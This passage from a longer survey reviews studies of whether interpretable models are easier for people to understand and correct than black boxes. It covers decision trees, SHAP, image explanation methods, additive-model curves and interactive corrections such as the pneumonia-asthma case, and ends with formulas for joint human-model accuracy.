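- a decision tree, shown as a diagram
- a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off
- a random forest with no further explanation
- the same forest with SHAP charts.

Each participant used one interpretable system and one black box, in random order. For each system, they predicted how it would classify one pupil or house and named the system's most important feature overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

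People did not do significantly better with the interpretable systems than with the black boxes on either task. They found the interpretable systems more confusing in both fields, and the property workers felt they understood them less well than the black boxes. The table gives some of the results for the school workers. "Confused" means an average confusion rating of at least 4 out of 5.

| System | People | Confused (%) | Named the most important feature (%) |
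|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83 | 27 | 78 |
| Linear regression | 77 | 53 | 94 |
| Random forest | 69 | 20 | 87 |
| Random forest with SHAP | 91 | 38 | 96 |

More than half of the people who used the regression felt confused by it, but nearly all of them named the right feature.

For houses, how well people understood each model depended on the question. When they had to predict the system's output, they did significantly better with the tree than with the regression or the unexplained forest, and the forest caught up only when it came with SHAP charts. When they had to name the most important feature, they did worst with the tree. The answers of people shown the tree were spread over three features, and the most popular got only 30 of 76 votes. About 85% of those shown the regression or the SHAP charts were right. Bell and colleagues think that many people shown the tree picked the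 feature at the top, or one at the end of a branch, although the instructions had told them how important each feature was.

The accuracy results also depend on the measure. In both fields, the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best interpretable model 88%. But the school could tutor only a quarter of its pupils, and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. The researchers therefore also measured precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, among the 25% of cases each model ranked highest. For pupils, the best model of each kind reached 77%. For houses, the best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%.

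Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may often be both the most accurate models and the easiest for users to understand, but their housing results don't establish this. No participant used XGBoost, the black box with 85% precision. The forest that participants used had 78% precision, the same as the tree.

The comparison of understanding has weaknesses too. Every participant saw a list of the features, shaded by their overall importance to the system, so even the "unexplained" forest came with an explanation that nearly revealed the answer to the naming task. Some participants misread that task and named the feature that seemed most important for the individual pupil or house they were shown. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the scores too low.

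Each person also answered only one question of each type per system, so a lucky guess counted as understanding. If three quarters of 160 people answer correctly under each of two conditions, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about nine percentage points. The study found no difference, but it could have missed a fairly large advantage for either kind of model. It does show that people who work in the field will not necessarily find a model easier to use because it is called interpretable.

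Bell and colleagues suggest that too much information overwhelms people. In the school study, confused participants were much worse at predicting the outputs of every system except the unexplained forest. But people who find such tasks difficult may be both more confused and more often wrong, whatever the screen shows. To settle this, researchers would have to vary how much information they show about the same model.

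### Explanations of images

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested interpretable image classifiers in 19 online studies with 50 people each. It compared four methods. Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, marks the regions of a picture that mattered to an ordinary neural network. The other three are interpretable designs. ProtoPNet is a prototype network, BagNet scores small patches of the picture separately and adds up the scores, and ProtoTree arranges comparisons with prototypes in a decision tree.

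In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to choose the correct answer, so guessing would score 25%. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the bird species, which forced people to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

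| Method | Correct predictions that people believed (%) | Wrong predictions that people believed (%) | Right choice among four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. When the network was right, they chose the correct answer from four options more often with the post-hoc heatmaps than with any of the interpretable designs. When it was wrong, people using Grad-CAM chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

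BagNet always predicts the species whose heatmap has the most red. Although this rule is simple, people identified the model's prediction only 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the leading candidates probably look too similar for people to see which has the most red.

ProtoTree's full tree contains 511 comparisons, with up to ten on the way to a prediction. This overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers asked participants to make only the last two comparisons. Participants understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly. But their ratings of how similar two image parts looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own similarity scores.

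Participants also rated their own understanding on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 after the instructions, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after they learned how they had done. Several said they had expected to do better.

Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people would use it instead. On average, participants wanted an extra 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkouts, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They were therefore willing to give up more accuracy for explanations when more was at stake. However, the question was hypothetical, and participants had just believed most of the wrong predictions they saw, so they may have valued the explanations more than their usefulness warranted.

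These participants were not bird experts, and an ornithologist might learn more from a matched wing or tail. Each method also had its own interface, which may partly explain the differences between methods.

### Choosing a model by how fast people can use it

If counting leaves is unreliable, a developer can let people's performance decide between models that are about equally accurate. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model *M* that maximises

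*p*(*X* | *M*) · *p*(*M*).

The first factor is high if *M* predicts the data *X* accurately enough. The second, the prior *p*(*M*), is high if *M* is easy for people to use. Researchers normally base the prior on a count, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. Lage and colleagues instead gave people a tree and a case, and timed how long they took to work out the tree's prediction. A shorter average time meant a higher *p*(*M*).

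Testing hundreds of trees on people would cost too much, so the method leaves most of the work to a computer:

1. The computer trains hundreds of different trees that all reach a set accuracy.
2. People work through several cases with one of the trees.
3. From their times, the computer estimates how long people would need for the other trees, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times.
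4. It picks a promising tree for the next test, and the cycle repeats about ten times.

On census data, trees had to be at least 80% accurate, and the best reached 83%, so choosing the tree with the fastest responses could reduce accuracy by at most three points. Over the rounds, response times fell to about those of the best trees that any of the usual counts would have selected.

No single count, such as the number of questions or features, would have found the right tree on both of the data sets that people worked on. For the mushroom data, where the trees classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, the search ended with a tree that had the fewest questions and the shortest paths. For the census data, it ended with one that used the fewest features. These can be quite different trees, because a tree that tests income five times, with a different cut-off each time, has long paths but only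 one feature. In simulations, Lage and colleagues found that the best tree by one count could rank far down by another. They also found that estimating the right measure from a few cases could be better than calculating the wrong one precisely.

The participants were a small group of machine-learning researchers. In a pilot with ordinary online workers, response times varied so much between people that the method would have been too expensive. Speed is also only one part of understanding, because an officer can trace one applicant's path through a tree in seconds without knowing how the tree treats other applicants.

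### Topics that predict well but mean less

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) found a trade-off between how well models predict and how meaningful their topics are, even among models that all present their results in the same form. A topic model sorts the words in thousands of articles into topics, groups of words that tend to occur together, and describes each article as a mixture of topics. People use the topics to browse large collections, so the topics have to make sense. Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words in articles left out of its training.

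Chang and colleagues tested whether topics were meaningful by showing people the five most probable words of a topic mixed with an intruder, a word that did not belong. Most people who see "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick out "apple". If a topic is incoherent, they pick a word other than the intruder. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5% of people took "taxis" for the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. In a similar test, people saw the start of an article with four topics and had to find the one to which the model gave a low probability for that article.

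Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which also learns which topics tend to appear together, usually had the best likelihood, but people did worst with its topics on both tests. More generally, models with a higher likelihood tended to have less coherent topics. The researchers suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained.

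A structural count would have missed this, because a list of five words is equally short whichever model produced it. But part of the effect may come from the test. An intruder from one topic may seem to belong in a closely related one, which puts the correlated topic model at a disadvantage. The results show that a developer who selects models only by predictive score can end up with less meaningful ones. They do not show that more accurate loan decisions would be harder to understand, because likelihood measures how well a model predicts words.

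### Reading the curves of additive models

Additive models do well in accuracy comparisons between interpretable models, and their advocates usually assume that people can read the curves. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading such curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The 144 curves came from three types of additive model trained on 20 real data sets. The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse:

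effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

This formula explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. Because of the logarithm, a second kink adds about 0.56 to the predicted effort, while a twelfth adds only 0.11. For the same feature in the same data, the three types of model drew curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, which gives predicted efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. All three are additive models, so they would appear in the same place on a chart of model types.

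A developer could use the formula to choose the smoother of two equally accurate models without running a user study. But the ratings are self-reports about single curves with no labels or context, whereas a loan officer would have to combine many curves. Kruschel and colleagues also excluded 26 of their 83 recruits for failing a short graph-reading test, so the results describe people who read graphs well. In a preliminary analysis, more people misread values from the curves that the formula rated as harder.

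Terms for pairs of features are harder still to understand. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a study in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour of day affects predicted bicycle rentals. They were right 54% of the time with the paper's separate curves for different conditions, and 34% of the time with one curve plus heatmaps for the pairs. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better with the heatmaps, scoring 31%, compared with 65% with the separate curves.

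The study was small, and the researchers did not vary the order of the two displays, so practice may have affected the result. The result still matters for the accuracy comparisons because part of the explainable boosting machine's accuracy comes from pair terms. If people misread those terms two thirds of the time, a benchmark that counts the whole model as interpretable may overstate how well users understand it.

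### What this means for charts of the trade-off

Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) tested the usual ranking of model types in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* They compared five common algorithms on four data sets and asked users how explainable the results were. They found a "much less gradual" pattern than the usual charts, in which explainability falls steadily as performance rises. The pattern also depended on the situation, and they concluded that rankings based on theory do not carry over from one application to another. In a later dissertation, Herm described the algorithms as falling into three groups. These results concern users' perceptions, which may differ from what the users could do with the models. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) kept the title for a journal article on the same question.

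Performance measurements from the other experiments support that advice. On the housing task, the decision tree ranks above linear regression when users have to predict the model's output, but below it when they have to name the most important feature. A chart like DARPA's, which gives each type of model a single position, cannot show both rankings. It also gives a tree with four leaves the same position as one with 511 comparisons.

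A point on such a chart is meaningful only if it represents a specific combination of model, presentation, users and task. The bank could produce two such points by showing some of its loan officers the ten-line score and others the curves of an additive model, then asking each group to predict its model's decisions on the same thirty past applications. It could then plot each group's results, with margins of error, against the accuracy of its model. One model might do better on both measures, in which case the bank would have no trade-off to make.

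The same test applies to Rudin's recommendation to replace black boxes with interpretable models. A model's form shows that its makers meant people to understand it, but not whether people do. If the officers cannot predict what the ten-line score will do, a bank that gave up a point of accuracy to use it may have gained nothing.

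## What happens to accuracy when users correct a model they can read

A loan officer who understands the ten-line score may notice that one of its lines is wrong. In interactive machine learning she can change that line herself, in a loop of four steps:

1. The system shows the reasons for its predictions, such as the points it adds for each missed payment.
2. The officer removes a feature, changes a weight or redraws a curve.
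3. The system updates the model and its predictions.
4. The system measures the new model's accuracy, and the officer decides what to change next.

Accuracy rises if the officer's change reflects something the training data do not show, for example that one branch stopped recording missed payments for a year. It falls if she is mistaken. Other steps can also lower accuracy. The reasons on the screen come from the training data, so she may pick up a chance pattern from them and feed it back as if it were her own knowledge. The update may give her change too little or too much weight. If she keeps every change that raises accuracy on a small set of cases, she may fit the model to the peculiarities of those cases. The loop also takes time she could have spent supplying more training examples.

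### Correcting an email sorter

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the loop with EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, in this case hockey and baseball. It started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as separate evidence for one folder or the other. The classifier estimates how likely a word is in a given folder as

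(*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*).

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's labelled messages, and the sums run over all the words on the classifier's list. *p* is the number of imaginary occurrences added to the count, usually one, so that words that have not yet appeared do not get a probability of zero.

The program shows each word's probabilities as two bars, one per folder, and dragging a bar upwards increases *p* for that word in that folder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list has ten words, which together occur 40 times in each folder, and that every *p* starts at 1. "Stanley", the name of a hockey trophy, occurs four times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 4)/(10 + 40), or 10%, for hockey and 1/50, or 2%, for baseball, so each "Stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 5. If the user drags the hockey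 bar up to 25%, the program raises *p* from 1 to 11, because (11 + 4)/(20 + 40) is 25%. Each "Stanley" then multiplies the odds by 12.5.

If the user later labels more messages and the real counts double, the program doubles the imaginary counts too. Otherwise the probability would drop to 19%, and the user's correction would have less effect as the training data grew. Users could also add words, remove them and undo any change. Small arrows showed how each action had affected the predictions.

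Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the sorting as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier puts there). A perfect classifier scores 1.

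| Classifier | Users who could correct words (F1) | Users who could only label (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Short word list, as in the experiment | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All words, which the researchers rebuilt afterwards | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The explanations also taught people how the classifier worked. Users of the full program scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of their understanding, compared with 10.4 for the others, mainly because they realised that inconspicuous words counted too. Few people in either group understood that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions. People who understood more tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

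### Why the experiment supports both sides

The first row of the table supports the view that users can make a readable model more accurate. With only ten labelled messages, the classifier had little evidence about most words, and people who knew the two sports could supply it directly. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted weights 18.3 times. Their longer lists, about 36 words by the end, may explain part of their lead, since the labellers' program always kept only the ten most informative words. But Kulesza and colleagues had already found that automatically chosen lists of up to 50 words did no better than lists of ten, so length alone probably does not explain the gap.

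The second row supports the view that a less readable model with more data is better. For the labellers, using every word in the messages instead of only ten raised F1 by 0.17, about twice what the other group had gained by correcting words. Nobody would read through a list that long, so keeping the model short enough to read greatly reduced its accuracy.

For the second row, however, Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt those classifiers from the labels alone and dropped the changes to words. The row therefore compares an average of 182 labels from one group with 47 from the other, and does not test corrections. Nobody tried a classifier that used all the words as well as the corrections, although Kulesza and colleagues suggest that a combination may work best where labelling is quick.

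The result also depends on whether one compares the groups after equal time or equal numbers of actions. In the same half hour, the labellers performed 182 actions, counting both labels and word changes, and the other group about 108. After equal numbers of actions, the labellers were never ahead with either word list. Labelling a hockey message takes a few seconds, but a bank has to wait months or years to learn whether a new borrower repays. This favours corrections for a lender with a new product and few past loans, but not for an established lender with 50,000 labelled loans.

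Letting users correct a model can also distract them from labelling. Three users of the full program labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

Users who read a model can also discover that its training data are about a different question from the one they are asking. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 86% on one data set, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

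Another method in the project learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their risk of dying. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have put them in danger.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project decided against the neural networks. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without that feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change the weight by hand.

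Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 of these patients, using an additive model with ten pair terms. They also trained such models on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The table shows the AUC of each method.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (%) | Return to hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.32 | 75.23 |
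| Random forest | 84.60 | 76.71 |
| Boosted trees | 84.93 | 78.35 |
| Additive model, curves only | 85.42 | 77.95 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 85.76 | 78.33 |

The additive model with pair terms lost essentially no accuracy on either task. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that the pneumonia model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. But the model for hospital returns has more than 4,000 terms, so a doctor can read only the few that matter most for a particular patient.

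The new pneumonia model had learned the asthma pattern again, and its curves revealed problems that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also got early, intensive treatment. The heart rate curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. No recorded rate was between 40 and 120, so someone had apparently entered normal values as zero.

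A doctor can repair the asthma curve by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a repaired model, and their test data could not have shown the benefit. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that predicts low risk for them is more accurate than a repaired one would be. The repair helps only when doctors use the model to decide whom to admit. It may also be incomplete, because training divides a shared effect among correlated features and some of the asthma pattern might remain in the curve for wheezing.

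### Editing curves with GAM Changer

In *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) built a tool for making such repairs. In their example, a doctor selects the part of the pneumonia curve between ages 81 and 87 and replaces it with a gradual rise. The tool immediately shows how the edit changes the model's performance and what kinds of patients it affects. It also keeps a history, so doctors can record their reasons and reverse an edit. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a fuller account of the tool, adds that users see how many cases lie in the selected region before they accept or discard a change.

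The age curve is a harder case than asthma because nobody knows why the risk jumps at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an accident of the data. Smoothing the curve should improve predictions for new patients if the jump is an accident. If it reflects how doctors behave, smoothing will make the model less accurate on hospital records, though the smoothed curve may still be right for deciding who needs care. Users cannot tell which explanation is correct from the performance figures on the screen.

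### The Con Edison power grid

In Rudin's project with the utility Con Edison on New York's electrical grid, users' corrections improved the data as well as the model. She told Scallan that she began with a black box, which was "a disaster" and recommended repairs that made no sense. She said accuracy became much better than the black boxes had ever achieved after she switched to very simple models and the power engineers helped correct both the models and the data.

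She gives no figures for this improvement in the interview, and part of it may have come from the repaired data, which could also have helped a black-box model.

### When users fit the model to noise

The engineers knew things about the cables that the tables left out, but people who mainly react to a word and a score on a screen may add nothing. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The participants saw 56 words one at a time, each with some examples of its use and the classifier's F1 with and without it, and decided whether to keep each word. They removed 28 on average.

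On the 100 reviews that supplied these scores, the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a change small enough to be due to chance. The apparent improvement was therefore overfitting. An accuracy measured on 100 reviews can easily be four points too high or too low, and the differences that participants saw on the screen averaged four to five points.

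How positive or negative a word sounded influenced participants about three times as much as the score did. Wu and colleagues then simulated users who relied on the score, the sound of the word or a mixture of the two, in 97,200 runs with several algorithms and data sets. None of these approaches improved the classifiers on average. Edits were slightly helpful with 500 examples and slightly harmful with 5,000. This fits the EluciDebug result, since those users started with ten examples.

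The study is a weaker test of interpretable models than it may seem, because participants saw the effect of only one word at a time and never the whole model, a random forest with about 6,460 words and phrases. They also could not add words. The study's warning about repeated scoring applies to other tools too, such as GAM Changer and the one in *Editable XAI* (2026), where 14 people edited a rule while watching an accuracy indicator. A bank could guard against this problem by setting aside some past loans and testing the final score on them once, after the officers have finished editing.

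### Allowing for what users have already seen

A separate test set detects overfitting but does not prevent it. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tried to remove one cause of overfitting, which is counting the same training data twice. This happens when a program shows users what it has learned and then treats their answers as independent evidence.

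Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance that the word "sturdy" helps to predict a product's rating, which is odds of 4 to 1. A user sees this and answers 90%, or 9 to 1. A naive program multiplies the two odds and gets 36 to 1, or 97%, which is higher than either estimate. Daee and colleagues assume that the user's answer already combines the program's estimate with her own knowledge, as Bayes' theorem prescribes, so they divide 9 by 4 to get her own contribution, 2.25 to 1. Multiplying the program's 4 by 2.25 then gives 9 to 1, the same odds as her answer.

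They recruited 48 people for a task with reviews of kitchen products and analysed the answers of 45. The model was a linear formula that predicted a rating from one to five stars. It had only 500 reviews to learn from and 824 possible keywords, so the data were scarce. Participants used sliders to rate the relevance of 70 keywords. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the program's estimates for the other 22.

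| Source of information | Mean squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| Training data only | 1.835 |
| With users' answers, sliders starting at zero | 1.749 |
| With users' answers, sliders starting at the program's estimates | 1.744 |
| The same answers after the correction | 1.705 |

The program's estimates influenced users' answers. For example, the program rated the relevance of "best" at 89%, and users who saw this figure answered 90% on average, while those who started from zero answered 80%. The correction lowered the error for all 22 users who had seen the estimates, even though ten of them said they had not paid much attention to the figures, and nobody combines probabilities exactly as the method assumes.

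This experiment is better evidence for user corrections than the film-review study, because the model was readable in form and the improvement held on 4,649 new reviews. Error fell by about 7% in total, with 5 points of that coming from the users' answers alone. Unlike in the film-review study, users never saw an accuracy score, which may have kept them from trying to raise it.

### Correcting the explanations of a black box

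Users cannot usefully edit the weights of a large neural network, but they can correct a post-hoc explanation of its predictions and have a program retrain the network accordingly. Researchers call this explanatory interactive learning. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys several ways of doing it. An earlier experiment's classifier, which recognised wolves by the snow in the picture, can illustrate two of them.

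A user who sees the snow highlighted marks it as irrelevant. A method called CAIPI turns this correction into new training data, such as copies of the picture with something else in place of the snow and the label "wolf" unchanged. A method called RRR changes the training objective instead. It minimises

prediction error + λ × (influence of the parts that the user marked as irrelevant),

where λ sets the weight of the user's correction. The mammogram classifier IAIA-BL used a similar penalty.

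Such corrections can lower accuracy on the original test set, because snow helps to identify wolves there, but they should raise it on pictures without snow. The classifier of posts about religion got worse on similar posts but better on web pages after its makers removed many misleading words. The method also has the limits of post-hoc explanation, since a user cannot correct a feature that the explanation leaves out.

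Redirecting a model without retraining it has been less successful. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) used a bird classifier that divides a photograph into 49 patches and matches them with patches from training photographs. Eighteen machine-learning experts looked at its predictions, half of which were correct, and judged whether each was right. Their judgements were accurate 72.7% of the time with fixed explanations, and 73.6% of the time when they could also choose which patches the classifier should use and see its new prediction. The difference was not significant.

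Steering the classifier did not help people catch its mistakes. They rejected 60.1% of wrong predictions with fixed explanations and 59.4% when they could steer. If a wrong prediction stayed the same after they steered, they rejected it only 52.6% of the time, perhaps because it now looked more credible. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds were mostly large and centred in the images, so the classifier was usually focused on the right area already. Most participants were also machine-learning students, who may have had little knowledge of birds to add.

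### What giving feedback does to trust

People who correct a system may come to think less of it, even if it improves. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people photographs in which a program had supposedly marked the human faces. The researchers had made the marks themselves, with errors in 18 of the 90 photographs. About half of the participants corrected the marks, believing the program would learn from them. The rest only said whether the marks were right.

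Participants who made corrections trusted the program less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether it got better, got worse or stayed the same over the three rounds. Fixing an error takes longer than confirming a correct answer, so they may have remembered the errors more vividly. No model learned anything in this experiment, so the corrections lowered people's opinion of the program without affecting its accuracy. Participants also saw no reasons for the outputs they corrected.

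The effect now looks less certain. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) analysed an expanded version of the face experiment with 107 people, some of them from the original study. The differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes both as lower. In two new experiments, with 144 and 94 people, some participants corrected the words listed as a text classifier's reasons. Their corrections had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy either.

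In both text experiments, participants thought the classifier was improving, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. People who make this mistake cannot judge from their impressions whether their corrections are working, so they still need to test the classifier on cases they have not used.

### Correcting language models

Recent studies have applied the loop to language models. Users correct the reasoning or program that a model writes, and the model then tries again.

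People have to find a faulty step before they can correct it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants located the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time when they read the reasoning as ordinary text and 85.2% of the time when they used an interactive graph. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) introduces Hippo, a tool that displays the reasoning as a tree that users can edit before the model gives its final answer. In its study, 16 people reported how much control they had over the reasoning and what they thought of the answers.

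*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a direct measure of successful correction. Participants check a model's solutions to mathematical word problems and write feedback at the step where they see a mistake. The "correction likelihood" is the share of wrong first answers that become right after this feedback.

*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) reports a gain from real users' corrections. Twenty people taught a system activities that people do together by demonstrating and describing them. The system turned each demonstration into a program and presented what it had learned as a narrated demonstration of its own, which the users could correct. The programs became 16.7% more complete on average, though the improvement varied widely. Sixteen of the 20 users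 had time for only one round of feedback.

Part of such a gain might have come from the second attempt alone. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared giving a language model feedback with letting it try again without any. Feedback that a model wrote for itself added little beyond retrying, while the strongest outside teachers added considerably more. How well the model could use feedback mattered more than which teacher gave it. An experiment with human users would need the same comparison. One group's corrections would go to the model, while another group's model would try again without them.

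## The accuracy of a person and a model deciding together

Suppose the bank's model only recommends a decision for each applicant, and a loan officer accepts or overrules it. Unlike the users in the previous section, she does not edit the model. The bank then cares about joint accuracy, which is how often she reaches the right decision after seeing the model's output.

For a yes-or-no decision, joint accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *w* the share of its right answers that she overrules, and *c* the share of its errors that she catches. She is right if the model is right and she accepts its answer, which happens in *a*(1 − *w*) of all cases. She is also right if the model is wrong and she overrules it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*c* of cases. Therefore

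joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a black box is right 92% of the time. The officer cannot see how it reaches its predictions, so she catches only 10% of its errors, and she overrules 2% of its right answers. Joint accuracy is 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.1, or about 91.0%, which is lower than the black box's accuracy alone. An interpretable model is right only 90% of the time, but she catches half of its errors and still overrules 2% of its right answers. Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 93.2%, so she decides more accurately with the less accurate model. Catching 28% of its errors would be enough to match her joint accuracy with the black box.

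Overruling helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*. A model with 90% accuracy gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so *c* has to be more than nine times *w*. For a model with 99% accuracy, *c* has to be more than 99 times *w*. The more accurate the model, the more selective the officer has to be to improve on it. If she overruled answers at random, *c* would equal *w*, and her overruling would lower accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time.

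The case for interpretable models in joint decisions therefore depends on whether reading a model raises *c* without raising *w* too much.

### Training a model for its user

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out a theory for a user who either accepts the model's answer or solves the case herself. A right decision earns her 1 point and a wrong one costs her β points. Solving the case costs another λ points in effort, and she gets it right with probability *q*. She does best to accept the model's answer whenever its confidence is at least

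*q* − λ/(1 + β).

If she is always right when she solves a case herself, but loses half a point for solving it and one point for a wrong decision, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the model's accuracy makes no difference, because she ignores its answer. A model could therefore be less accurate on those cases and still be more useful, as long as it gave her more right answers above the threshold.

The researchers trained classifiers to maximise this user's expected payoff and compared them with ordinary classifiers, using simulated users who followed the rule exactly. On one artificial data set, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, but the average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real data sets, the payoff fell. For a linear classifier predicting deaths in hospital, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765, although accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points. The payoff implied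 by the classifier's own probabilities had risen, so the training had improved its target but not the actual payoff. On data about credit risk and repeat offending, the payoff was 0.5, which is what a user earns by solving every case herself, so the retrained classifiers had apparently stopped giving advice she could use.

The theory proves that a person can do worse with the most accurate model than with a less accurate one, but these results do not suggest that this is common. The theory also assumes that the user relies only on the model's confidence, which a black box can provide just as well as an interpretable model.

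### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In earlier experiments, explanations had often helped people make better decisions, but the AI alone would have done better. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time by themselves and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Its 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions.

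About 100 people took part in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews were highlighted words chosen by either LIME or a human expert, and those for the logic questions were short arguments by an expert.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different. To raise accuracy from 84% to 89%, the people who saw no explanation must have corrected at least 31% of the AI's errors, or more if they also overruled some of its right answers.

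In the other two tasks, too, every team did better than either partner alone, and adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the formula, *w* and *c* both fell, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy on the AI's errors by about 5%, perhaps because most people found those errors easy to spot.

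*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a later reanalysis, offers a reason for these results. It estimates how much an explanation could add to what people already know about the right answer. For the reviews, an explanation could add very little, since anyone who reads a review has already seen the highlighted words. In an experiment on deceptive text, which people judge poorly, all three kinds of explanation improved decisions.

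Making an explanation more convincing does not make up for a lack of new information. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations and smaller with explanations designed to persuade.

### A readable formula for apartment prices

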